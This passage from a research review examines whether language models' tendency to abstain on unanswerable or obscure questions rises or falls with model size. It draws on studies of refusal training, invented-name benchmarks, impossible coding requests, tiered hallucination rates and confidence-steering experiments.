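Every model refused unanswerable problems less often after training. On one set of word problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B model refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three models refused 1% or less afterwards. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had written by, for example, deleting a necessary number. Only a refusal earned the point on these problems.

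| Model | Refusals after ordinary training | Refusals with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on GSM8K, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% |

The refusal columns cover the same word problems, and GSM8K is a set of answerable school mathematics problems. For the three larger models, rewarding refusals on a tenth of the problems greatly increased refusals. The increase carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where the ordinary Qwen 7B model's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell slightly, but Shi and colleagues do not report how much of that loss came from false abstentions and how much from wrong answers.

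The 1.5B model hardly changed at this dose. But when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, its average refusal rate across the three unanswerable test sets rose to about 90%, so it could learn to refuse but needed more unanswerable examples.

### Ten updates on one problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, show that training on a single problem can move the threshold. They trained Qwen 3 models on a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, in which the price drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes but the price for the first 16 minutes is missing.

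The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy stays fixed and has an instruction to answer answerable questions and abstain on the rest. The other copy has no instruction and writes 32 attempts at the problem. At each word of each attempt, training moves the second copy's probabilities closer to those of the first. Li and Gu repeated this ten times without telling the model that the problem was unanswerable. They then tested it without the instruction on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in mathematics, history and science.

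| Qwen 3 | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | Accuracy on answerable questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 53.5% → 64.1% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 84.7% → 83.8% | 2.7 → 3.0 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| 4B | 47.0% → 86.1% | 0.0% → 3.2% | 90.6% → 87.1% | 2.9 → 2.9 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| 8B | 47.8% → 85.9% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 92.1% → 89.1% | 2.9 → 3.0 | 1.5 → 0.4 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with half a case added to each count. In the 4B and 8B models, the criterion moved a long way toward abstaining, while discrimination (d′), the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, hardly changed. The starting values of d′ are uncertain because, with no false abstentions, they depend heavily on the half-case correction.

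Measurements inside the 4B model also support this view. A probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with an average AUROC of about 0.96 both before and after training. Before training, the model's written reasoning identified the flaw in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still answered 43% of those 316. After training, that share was under 5%. The effect depended on the price missing from the training problem. When Li and Gu restored the price and trained on the now solvable problem, correct abstentions stayed at about 46%.

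The false abstentions account for most of the accuracy the two larger models lost on answerable questions. Li and Gu warn that further training on one problem gradually raises false abstentions on graduate-level science questions, where the model's lack of knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

Before training, the three sizes behaved much alike, and the smallest abstained slightly more than the others, which fits the view that size matters little. Training then raised correct abstentions by 39 and 38 points in the larger two models but by only 11 in the 1.7B model, which did better when Li and Gu just gave it the instruction (69.6%).

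The small model's overall score on the test peaked at 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten. Li and Gu attribute the decline to growing over-caution, but their figures don't support this, since the model's false abstention rate began and ended at 0.3%. If its accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same throughout, it must have abstained correctly on about 77% of the unanswerable ones after four updates and about 64% after ten. So by the end it seems to have either abstained less often or left more responses unfinished, which the test also counts as errors.

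### When the same training affects sizes differently

These uneven results are the main objection to treating size as unimportant. Incentives may determine which way a threshold moves, while size may affect how far it moves under the same training. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Li and Gu, the smallest model responded least to training that rewarded or demonstrated abstention. Neither result fully isolates size, because Shi and colleagues' 1.5B model was a mathematics specialist and Li and Gu tested only one model below 4B.

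Reinforcement learning gives some reasons to expect such differences. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering and refusing both earn zero on a problem the model never solves, so training on that problem favors neither. Training favors answering on problems the model solves some of the time, and models of different sizes will have different numbers of these. Training can also reward a refusal only if the model produces one, so a model that almost never refuses has few chances to learn when it should.

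Size may also affect the information a model can use to decide whether to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models of 3B to 14B parameters from five families. It measured the difference between each model's preference for words that begin an answer and its preference for words that begin an abstention, just before the model wrote its first word. This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, and larger models in a family generally did better. But every model favoured answering on some unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. If a larger model has a clearer signal, the same reward for abstaining should teach it to abstain more selectively.

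A small model may sometimes have an advantage in deciding whether to answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no Māori ability can easily abstain, whereas one with a little has to estimate whether its ability is sufficient to answer.

The clearest comparison comes from models that Kirichenko and colleagues included to study post-training. The Allen Institute for AI made these models by applying Tülu 3, its openly published recipe, to the 8B and 70B base versions of Llama 3.1. The recipe trains a model first to imitate example responses, then on preferences between responses, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows recall on AbstentionBench after each stage, and for Meta's own post-trained versions of the same base models.

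| Llama 3.1 version | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| Tülu 3, after imitation | 43% | 57% |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 53% | 67% |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |
| Meta's post-training | 66% | 64% |

Tülu 3 widened the gap between the 8B and 70B models from 5 to 15 points. Most of the widening happened in the first stage, where the 70B model gained 8 points and the 8B model lost one. The final stage lowered recall slightly at both sizes, much less than the reasoning training in s1.1 and the DeepSeek model did. Some of the Tülu 3 training examples closely resemble one of the benchmark's datasets, which may have raised the scores at both sizes.

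Meta's post-training left almost no gap between model sizes, with the 8B model slightly ahead. A researcher who tested only Meta's versions would conclude that size has no effect on abstention, while one who tested only the Tülu 3 versions would conclude that larger models abstain more reliably.

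## Whether abstention falls with size in recent model families

In more recent families, larger models sometimes abstain less than smaller ones, sometimes more, and sometimes about equally often, so the fall in avoidance that Zhou and colleagues found is not a general rule. The direction depends partly on the kind of question, and the larger of two models can abstain less than the smaller on one test but more on another.

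### Invented names

Jung and Gonen published *PhantomBench* in June 2026. Their program invents names for terms and for entities, such as events or conferences. To invent a term, it splits real words and joins the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then puts the new word into a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To invent an entity, it attaches a rare phrase to a common pattern, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". Jung and Gonen discarded the 28% of candidates that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A name missing from that collection could still exist, but the findings held when they also removed names found by a web search.

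Jung and Gonen asked each model whether the thing exists, what it is, and when and where it originated or happened. The table shows how often each model failed to abstain, which they call the hallucination rate. The first four columns of figures cover about 1,000 entities, and the last averages all four kinds of question for both terms and entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average, terms and entities |
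|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 14% | 31% | 32% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8% | 24% | 21% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% | 22% |

Abstention on invented names rose with size from 1.7B to 14B for every kind of question, then fell at 32B for every kind. The 32B model still abstained more than the 1.7B model on most questions about terms, but less on questions about the dates and places of entities. Alibaba trained every model from 1.7B to 14B by distillation but post-trained the 32B model differently, so the drop may have nothing to do with size.

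Jung and Gonen did not test the full range of Qwen 3 sizes on real names, so the improvement up to 14B could partly come from larger models abstaining more in general. In *HalluLens*, though, Qwen 2.5 showed hardly any general increase in abstention between 7B and 14B.

The two Llama models differ in release as well as size, and the release matters a good deal. In *HalluLens*, the same two models differed by 28 points in how often they accepted invented names. Of those points, 11 came from the step from 8B to 70B within one release, and 17 from the change of release at 70B.

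Further training can change abstention this much without any change in size. Jung and Gonen compared specialised models with general ones on invented terms from the specialised models' fields. Google's MedGemma 4B failed to abstain on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, while the general Gemma 3 4B failed on 90%. But BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, failed more often than the original (76% against 67%), as did SaulLM, a legal version (90% against 64%). By comparison, the average for Qwen 3 never changed by more than 11 points from one size to the next.

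Abstentions in this test can also contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found false information in 17%, usually because the model had gone on to discuss something related. A larger model that abstains more could therefore still mislead people.

### Questions about rooms

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models that interpret images as well as text. The models saw frames from a recording made inside a building and answered questions about it, as a household robot might. Half of the 3,272 questions had no answer, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" when the recording shows several white cabinets.

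Wu and colleagues conclude that scaling improves abstention within a family, but their figures for Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's series of image-reading models, show a less consistent pattern. Alibaba released each size in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" version, which reasons first. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

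| Qwen3-VL | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B Instruct | 24% | 12% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4B Instruct | 28% | 7% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 8B Instruct | 34% | 7% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 32B Instruct | 31% | 4% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2B Thinking | 26% | 9% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4B Thinking | 27% | 6% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 8B Thinking | 27% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 32B Thinking | 22% | 2% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

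Correct abstentions rise with size among the Instruct models up to 8B, then fall slightly. Among the Thinking models they barely change until 32B, where they fall. False abstentions fall too, and discrimination (d′) improves at every step in both series, so correct abstentions alone make the largest models look worse than they are.

The criterion (c) stays roughly level in the Instruct series, but shifts further toward answering as the Thinking models get larger. Better discrimination alone doesn't easily explain this, because more uncertainty about the unanswerable questions would lower c if the cut-off stayed the same. The 32B Thinking model is the best of the eight at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, yet it answers 78% of the unanswerable ones. People who took the same test abstained correctly 91% of the time.

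### Logic problems

The sharpest rise in abstention comes from two small models, and it is probably misleading. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B on 204 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion that is true, false or undetermined. They asked each model whether the conclusion followed from the premises and, separately, whether its opposite did, and compared the probabilities it gave to "YES" and "NO". A model counted as committing if it gave one of the two statements at least a 60% chance of "YES" and at least 10 points more than the other.

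By this measure, the 1.5B model committed to an answer on 31% of the problems and the 3B model on 7%. On a second set of problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. The larger model was right more often when it committed (80% compared with 51%), but the 80% is based on about 15 problems.

Neither model explicitly expressed uncertainty. The test counts a model as uncertain when it answers "NO" to both questions, so a bias toward "NO" looks the same as caution. The 3B model's two "YES" probabilities summed to only 0.115 on average, and it withheld an answer on more than nine in ten problems, regardless of whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined. Dong and colleagues found a similar preference for "no" behind some models' apparent reluctance to use tools. Mohammad and Hasan tried other word pairs, such as "True" and "False", and the 3B model still committed least, but a bias toward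 negative answers could persist with those words. The result is therefore weak evidence that the larger model is more careful.

They also compared Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B, and again the larger model committed to an answer less often (40% compared with 57%). This comparison is hard to interpret for the same reason, and the two models also come from different releases.

### Code that nobody could write

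Some of the impossible coding requests in *Refusing the Impossible* contradict a mathematical result, for example by asking for an exact count of the different items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name software that does not exist, such as "serde_ultra", a made-up Rust package. The researchers wrote 270 impossible requests and 91 similar ones that a programmer could fulfil.

OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and 120B both responded to 46% of the impossible requests with made-up or unworkable code. The smaller model refused 39% and the larger one 36%. In the remaining cases, the models found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled name. On mathematical and other theoretical impossibilities, the larger model failed slightly less often, 26% of the time compared with 30%. On nonexistent software, the failure rates were 80% and 79%. Each overall rate has a margin of error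 of about six points, so the test could have missed a modest effect of size.

The two gpt-oss models also differ less in size than their names suggest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger has nearly six times as many parameters in total, but it uses only 5.1 billion per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller. If abstention depends on computation per token as well as on how much a model can store, this pair is a weak test of the effect of size.

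The result was very different for Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming series without this design. Refusals rose from 18% at 7B to 48% at 32B, while failures fell from 69% to 37%. Neither model refused any of the 91 feasible requests, so the change didn't come from refusing everything.

Across all 17 models in the study, size helped more with some kinds of request than others. Failures on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% for models of up to 7B to 32% for those of at least 80B. Failures on nonexistent software fell only from 88% to 61%, and for invented JavaScript and Rust packages the largest models still failed 85% of the time. The size groups mix families and release years, so size is not the only difference between them. The pattern still makes sense, because a model can learn a theorem that rules a request out, but no document states that a package called "serde_ultra" doesn't exist.

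### Obscure subjects that do exist

When a question has an answer, it matters whether correct or wrong answers replace the abstentions. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew random subjects from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and asked each model for a short overview that included three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

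Each model answered 150 questions in each of ten rounds, at its default settings. A program first sorted the responses into abstentions, descriptions that matched the subject, and descriptions that did not. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Smaller → larger model | Abstained | Described something else | Described the right subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 405B | 31% → 38% | 30% → 7% | 39% → 55% |
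| gpt-oss 20B → 120B | 56% → 39% | 22% → 14% | 22% → 47% |
| GPT-5-mini → GPT-5 | 50% → 10% | 4% → 7% | 46% → 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Opus 4.1 | 49% → 37% | 7% → 7% | 44% → 57% |

Abstention fell with size in three of the four pairs, but mostly because the larger models recognised more of the subjects. The larger gpt-oss model abstained less and described the wrong thing less often. GPT-5 abstained 40 points less than GPT-5-mini, and nearly all of that difference was made up of descriptions of the right subject, though GPT-5 also described the wrong thing slightly more often.

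These figures somewhat overstate how well the models did, because a description can match the subject and still contain mistakes. About a quarter of the details requested from GPT-5 were wrong or missing. The program's sorting also agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

The two gpt-oss models abstained about equally often on impossible code, so the large fall here depends on the test and is not a fixed trait of the models. Llama 3.1 is even less consistent. From 8B to 405B, its abstention fell on the short Wikipedia questions in *HalluLens* but rose on these longer ones. Both tests cover obscure facts, so the kind of fact alone does not determine whether abstention rises or falls with size. One possible reason is that a small model can respond vaguely when asked for an overview, but not when asked for a date or a name.

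### AA-Omniscience and the tiers of closed families

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 hard questions about fields such as law, medicine and software. One question was which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The researchers told the models in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

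Among models with published parameter counts, accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some small models, including Nvidia's 9B Nemotron Nano, did unusually well on the net score. Because this comparison covers models from different developers, it shows that size is a poor guide when choosing among models in general, but not what happens as one family grows. Wrong answers can also become rarer without a fall in the hallucination rate, as with the o1 models on SimpleQA.

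Anthropic's Claude tiers, from lowest to highest, are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Jackson and colleagues report 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and, judging from its net score, about 31% wrong. The higher tier's share of correct answers was 20 points higher and its share of wrong answers 9 points higher, much as with Claude 3 Opus on SimpleQA.

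Those two models come from different releases. Within the 4.5 generation, the hallucination rate rises at each tier, from 26% for Haiku to 48% for Sonnet and 58% for Opus, according to Artificial Analysis figures reproduced by the blog Mr Branding (2025), though the blog does not give the effort settings. Voronoi, a data graphics site, gives the same figures for Haiku and Sonnet. Artificial Analysis (2025) put Haiku at 28% when the benchmark launched.

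Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so it is not certain that the tiers differ in size. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes Opus 4.1 as Anthropic's largest flagship and Sonnet 4.5 as a mid-tier model, so the order of the tiers probably follows size. But nobody outside the company can say how much larger Opus is than Haiku, or whether Anthropic trained them in the same way.

The newest figures come from the October 2026 revision of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis reports 68% accuracy and a net score of 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to a line that Anthropic sells above Opus. It therefore answered 22% of the questions incorrectly, and its hallucination rate was about 69%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and accuracy of at most 66%, so it answered at most about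 18% of the questions incorrectly, and its hallucination rate was at most about 53%.

Both models ran at maximum effort, and the higher tier again has the higher rate. But their version numbers differ, and the evidence that Fable is larger is indirect. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 was cheaper to run than Fable 5, and price is only a rough guide to size.

At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%. The two are probably successive releases, although their names suggest two sizes of one model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis described Gemini 4 Neon as continuing Google's fast release schedule, with a small gain over Carbon. The difference in hallucination rates therefore can't be attributed to size.

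In an older Google pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which model abstained more depended on the question. In Jung and Gonen's tests, Pro failed to abstain 31% of the time when asked where an invented term came from, compared with 16% for Flash. When asked for the date of an invented entity, Pro failed to abstain 26% of the time, compared with 38% for Flash. Flash also judged every response in that study, including its own.

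Hallucination rates can differ more between successive releases in one tier than between two tiers of the same generation. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, while the gap between Haiku and Opus in the 4.5 generation is 32 points. Newer releases don't always do better. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a rate of 50%, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus.

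### The comparisons side by side

The table gives abstention rates from the smallest model to the largest, except where noted. In the upper part, down to Qwen2.5-Coder, nobody could answer the questions, so more abstention is better. In the lower part, the questions have answers.

| Family and sizes | Test | Abstention as size grows | Is size the main difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B to 14B | Jung and Gonen, invented names | Rose, 79% → 93% | Yes |
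| Qwen 3, 14B to 32B | Jung and Gonen, invented names | Fell, 93% → 82% | No, post-training differs |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B | Jung and Gonen, invented names | Fell, 92% → 78% | No, two releases |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Bang and colleagues, invented names | Fell, 87% → 76% | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B to 14B | Bang and colleagues, invented names | Rose, 51% → 70% | Yes |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B to 8B | Li and Gu, unanswerable problems | Fell slightly, 54% → 48% | Yes |
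| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | Kirichenko and colleagues, many kinds | Level, 66% → 68% | Yes |
| Tülu 3, 8B to 70B | Kirichenko and colleagues, many kinds | Rose, 51% → 66% | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct, 2B to 32B | Wu and colleagues, rooms | Rose, 24% → 31%, with a peak at 8B | Probably |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking, 2B to 32B | Wu and colleagues, rooms | Fell slightly, 26% → 22% | Probably |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | Mohammad and Hasan, logic | Rose, 69% → 93% | Yes, but the measure is doubtful |
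| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | *Refusing the Impossible*, code | Level, 39% → 36% | Yes, but active size differs little |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B to 32B | *Refusing the Impossible*, code | Rose, 18% → 48% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | Bang and colleagues, short questions | Fell, 83% → 57% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | Robertson and colleagues, overviews | Rose, 31% → 38% | Yes |
| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | Robertson and colleagues, overviews | Fell, 56% → 39% | Yes, but active size differs little |
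| GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 | Robertson and colleagues, overviews | Fell, 50% → 10% | Unknown, sizes unpublished |
| Claude 3, Haiku to Opus | Wei and colleagues, short questions | Fell, 75% → 40% | Unknown, sizes unpublished |
| Claude 4.5, Haiku to Opus | Artificial Analysis, expert facts | Hallucination rate rose, 26% → 58% | Unknown, sizes unpublished |
| Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon | Artificial Analysis, expert facts | Hallucination rates of 4% and 11% | No, probably successive releases |

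Excluding the doubtful logic result, ten rows in the upper part of the table compare models that differ mainly in size. As size increased, abstention rose by 8 to 30 points in five of them, stayed about level in two, and fell by 4 to 11 points in three. So on questions that nobody can answer, recent families do not show a general decline in abstention as models grow.

However, four of the five rises come from Alibaba's models, so they may reflect how one company trains. The fifth comes from Tülu 3, which started from the same Llama base models that showed no change after Meta's own post-training.

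The effect of size can depend on the type of test, even within a single set of models. Between 1.7B and 8B, Qwen 3 got much better at abstaining on invented names, but slightly worse on problems with missing or contradictory information. Training on more text may help a model detect unfamiliar names without helping it detect missing numbers.

On questions with answers, abstention falls in most rows, most steeply in the GPT and Claude families. Nobody outside the companies knows the sizes of the models in these two families, or whether the smaller and larger ones had the same training.

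## Whether confidence is miscalibrated or used differently

When a larger model abstains less and gives more wrong answers, its confidence may be inflated, or it may answer at lower confidence than a smaller model does. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from outcome counts alone, so they also have to measure the model's confidence and how it affects whether the model answers.

### Recovering a threshold from confidence

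Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did both with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 27B version of Google's Gemma 3, a 671B DeepSeek model and an 80B Qwen model. They gave each SimpleQA question four possible answers. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and Golden Gate.

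In the first of four phases, the models had to choose one of these options and could not abstain. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The raw probabilities were far too high, so they applied temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number. For each model, they picked the number that made confidence match accuracy most closely on 1,000 other questions.

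In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve to the chance of abstaining, which fell as first-phase confidence rose. They call the confidence level at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain its implicit threshold. The table's accuracy figures for answered questions are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

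| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Accuracy of the answers it gave | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 77% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57% | 38.4% |

GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen were about equally accurate when they had to answer, yet their abstention rates ranged from 44% to 82%. Gemma abstained least and had by far the lowest threshold, not much above 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

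Confidence predicted abstention much better than did the question's difficulty, its wording, or how closely the retrieved Wikipedia text matched it. In GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these.

The exact thresholds are less certain. For GPT-4o, the paper's simpler regression on confidence alone implies a threshold of 56% instead of 77%. The type of question matters too. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of their questions, but it abstained on 52% of the short Wikipedia questions in *HalluLens*.

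These thresholds use corrected confidence, so Gemma starts to answer when about 38% of answers at that confidence would be right. It may accept a low chance of being right, or it may overestimate that chance. Undoing the correction gives a rough idea of which. If the three rejected options share the remaining probability equally, Gemma's 38% corresponds to a raw probability of about 89%, and GPT-4o's 77% to more than 99.9%. So if Gemma acts on its raw probabilities, it answers only when its confidence is fairly high, and much of the problem is that this confidence is inflated. GPT-4o has the higher threshold on both scales, so inflated confidence doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models.

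### Steering Gemma's confidence

The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it. The researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. To find a pattern for confidence, they took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In half of them, its best option was far ahead of the abstention option, and in the other half it was only slightly ahead. They used the difference in average internal activity between the two halves as the pattern. They then added this pattern or its opposite, at several strengths, while Gemma worked through 500 other questions.

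Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Between these two settings, the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59% to 54%. The extra answers it gave must therefore have been right about 51% of the time, so abstaining on those questions had removed about as many right answers as wrong ones.

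Kumaran and colleagues estimated that 67% of the steering effect came from probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, which they count as a change in confidence. They attributed another 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

The 67% is weaker evidence about confidence than it may seem, because the analysis measured confidence by the change in the gap between the best answer and the abstention option. That gap is almost the decision itself, since Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability and so abstained exactly when that was the abstention option. A greater willingness to answer would change the same gap. The experiment therefore shows that an internal signal controls abstention in Gemma, but it doesn't clearly show whether that signal represents confidence or willingness to answer.

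### Telling models which threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the researchers instructed the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. This is equivalent to varying the penalty for errors. All four models abstained more as T rose. Kalai and colleagues found a similar result when they stated the penalty in the prompt.

None of the models followed the instruction exactly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have been equally likely to answer or abstain when T = 80, but it reached that point at T = 46, so it was much more cautious than instructed. Qwen reached that point at T = 67, so it was also more cautious than instructed, but less so than GPT-4o.

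Confidence also affected the decision to answer more in some models than in others. A one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the instructed threshold in GPT-4o, 1.5 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. Exact compliance would give 1. Stricter instructions improved reliability only slightly. Each ten-point rise in the threshold made GPT-4o's remaining answers about one percentage point more accurate.

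How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that the other models received, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma always abstain at T = 100. If two model sizes are compared under a single prompt, a difference in how they respond to its wording could therefore look like a difference in their thresholds.

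### Stated confidence and internal signals

Kumaran and colleagues also measured stated confidence by showing each model its first-phase answer and asking it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the answer probabilities. But the ratings still helped to predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for the probabilities.

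The two confidence measures together left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. A regression with both measures and the other question features scored between 0.16 and 0.23, where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered contained further information about whether it would later abstain, which neither confidence measure nor the question's difficulty or wording could explain.

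A model might abstain less because it gives more weight to one internal signal and less to another, even if each signal is as accurate as before. Neither "worse calibration" nor "a lower threshold" would fully describe this change.

Other experiments suggest that models use their confidence imperfectly. Ackerman (2025) found that models' ability to base decisions on their own confidence was coarse and depended on the context. Similarly capable models differed in this ability, which Ackerman suggests may be partly due to post-training. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on related experiments, attributes some of the differences between models to their individual thresholds and to whether a question is multiple-choice or open.

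### How the same design could compare sizes

The four models came from different developers, and GPT-4o's size is unpublished, so these results don't show how thresholds change with size. To find out, researchers could put several sizes of one family through the same phases. For each model, they would find the point where it is equally likely to answer or abstain, then record its accuracy at that point and its uncorrected confidence. The table shows the expected results if only one thing changed as models grew.

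| What changes as the model grows | Accuracy at the tipping point | Uncorrected confidence at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| It knows more | Same | Same |
| Its confidence becomes more inflated | Falls | Same |
| It requires less confidence to answer | Falls | Falls |

A model that only gained knowledge would answer more questions, but its tipping point would not change. The tipping point therefore has an advantage over the hallucination rate and the criterion c, which can both change with knowledge alone. The AUROC from the first phase would show whether the larger model had also become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

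The fourth phase could show whether larger models follow a stated threshold more closely. If they do, a developer could make a large model more cautious by telling it the penalty for errors. If a large model answers too readily regardless of the prompt, it probably needs different training. Researchers would have to try several wordings at each size, given how Gemma responded.

The table's main weakness is the assumption that the model uses the measured confidence to decide whether to answer. Answer probabilities and stated ratings each explain only part of a model's abstention, so researchers should repeat the analysis with each measure. If both analyses indicate the same cause, the result would be fairly convincing.

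### Larger models and longer reasoning

Studies that compare model sizes have mostly measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, without examining how the model uses that confidence. In the preprint *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (2026), Sha and colleagues ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Reasoning ability rose reliably with size, but metacognitive sensitivity did not. In some series, the smallest models had higher sensitivity than the larger ones.

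According to Sha and colleagues, writing long and highly predictable reasoning before answering made large models more accurate but worse at evaluating their own answers. Training small models on large models' reasoning also reduced the small models' sensitivity. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports that all the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the finding may not apply to factual questions, where a model mainly needs to detect that it has not learned something.

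*Thinking Mode Induces Confidence Compression in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect on factual questions with size held constant. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 2,000 trivia questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised their accuracy but lowered the AUROC of their answer probabilities. In Qwen 3 8B, the AUROC fell by 0.23. The probabilities bunched together, with only 16% of the variance they had without reasoning.

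This bunching may occur because, once a model has written several paragraphs leading to an answer, that answer is the likely continuation whether or not the reasoning was sound. Its probability would then mostly reflect agreement with the preceding text. The model might still contain useful information about whether the answer is correct that this measure misses, so a fall in AUROC after reasoning doesn't prove that the information has been lost.

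Comparisons by size should control how much each model reasons. If larger models write longer reasoning, that alone may make their confidence look less informative. Distillation also complicates these comparisons. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen 3 models to imitate larger ones, so they may have inherited some of the larger models' poor self-evaluation, which would hide a difference between the sizes. Such inheritance could also help explain why the 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 did slightly worse than chance at ranking its own answers in Phalod's test.

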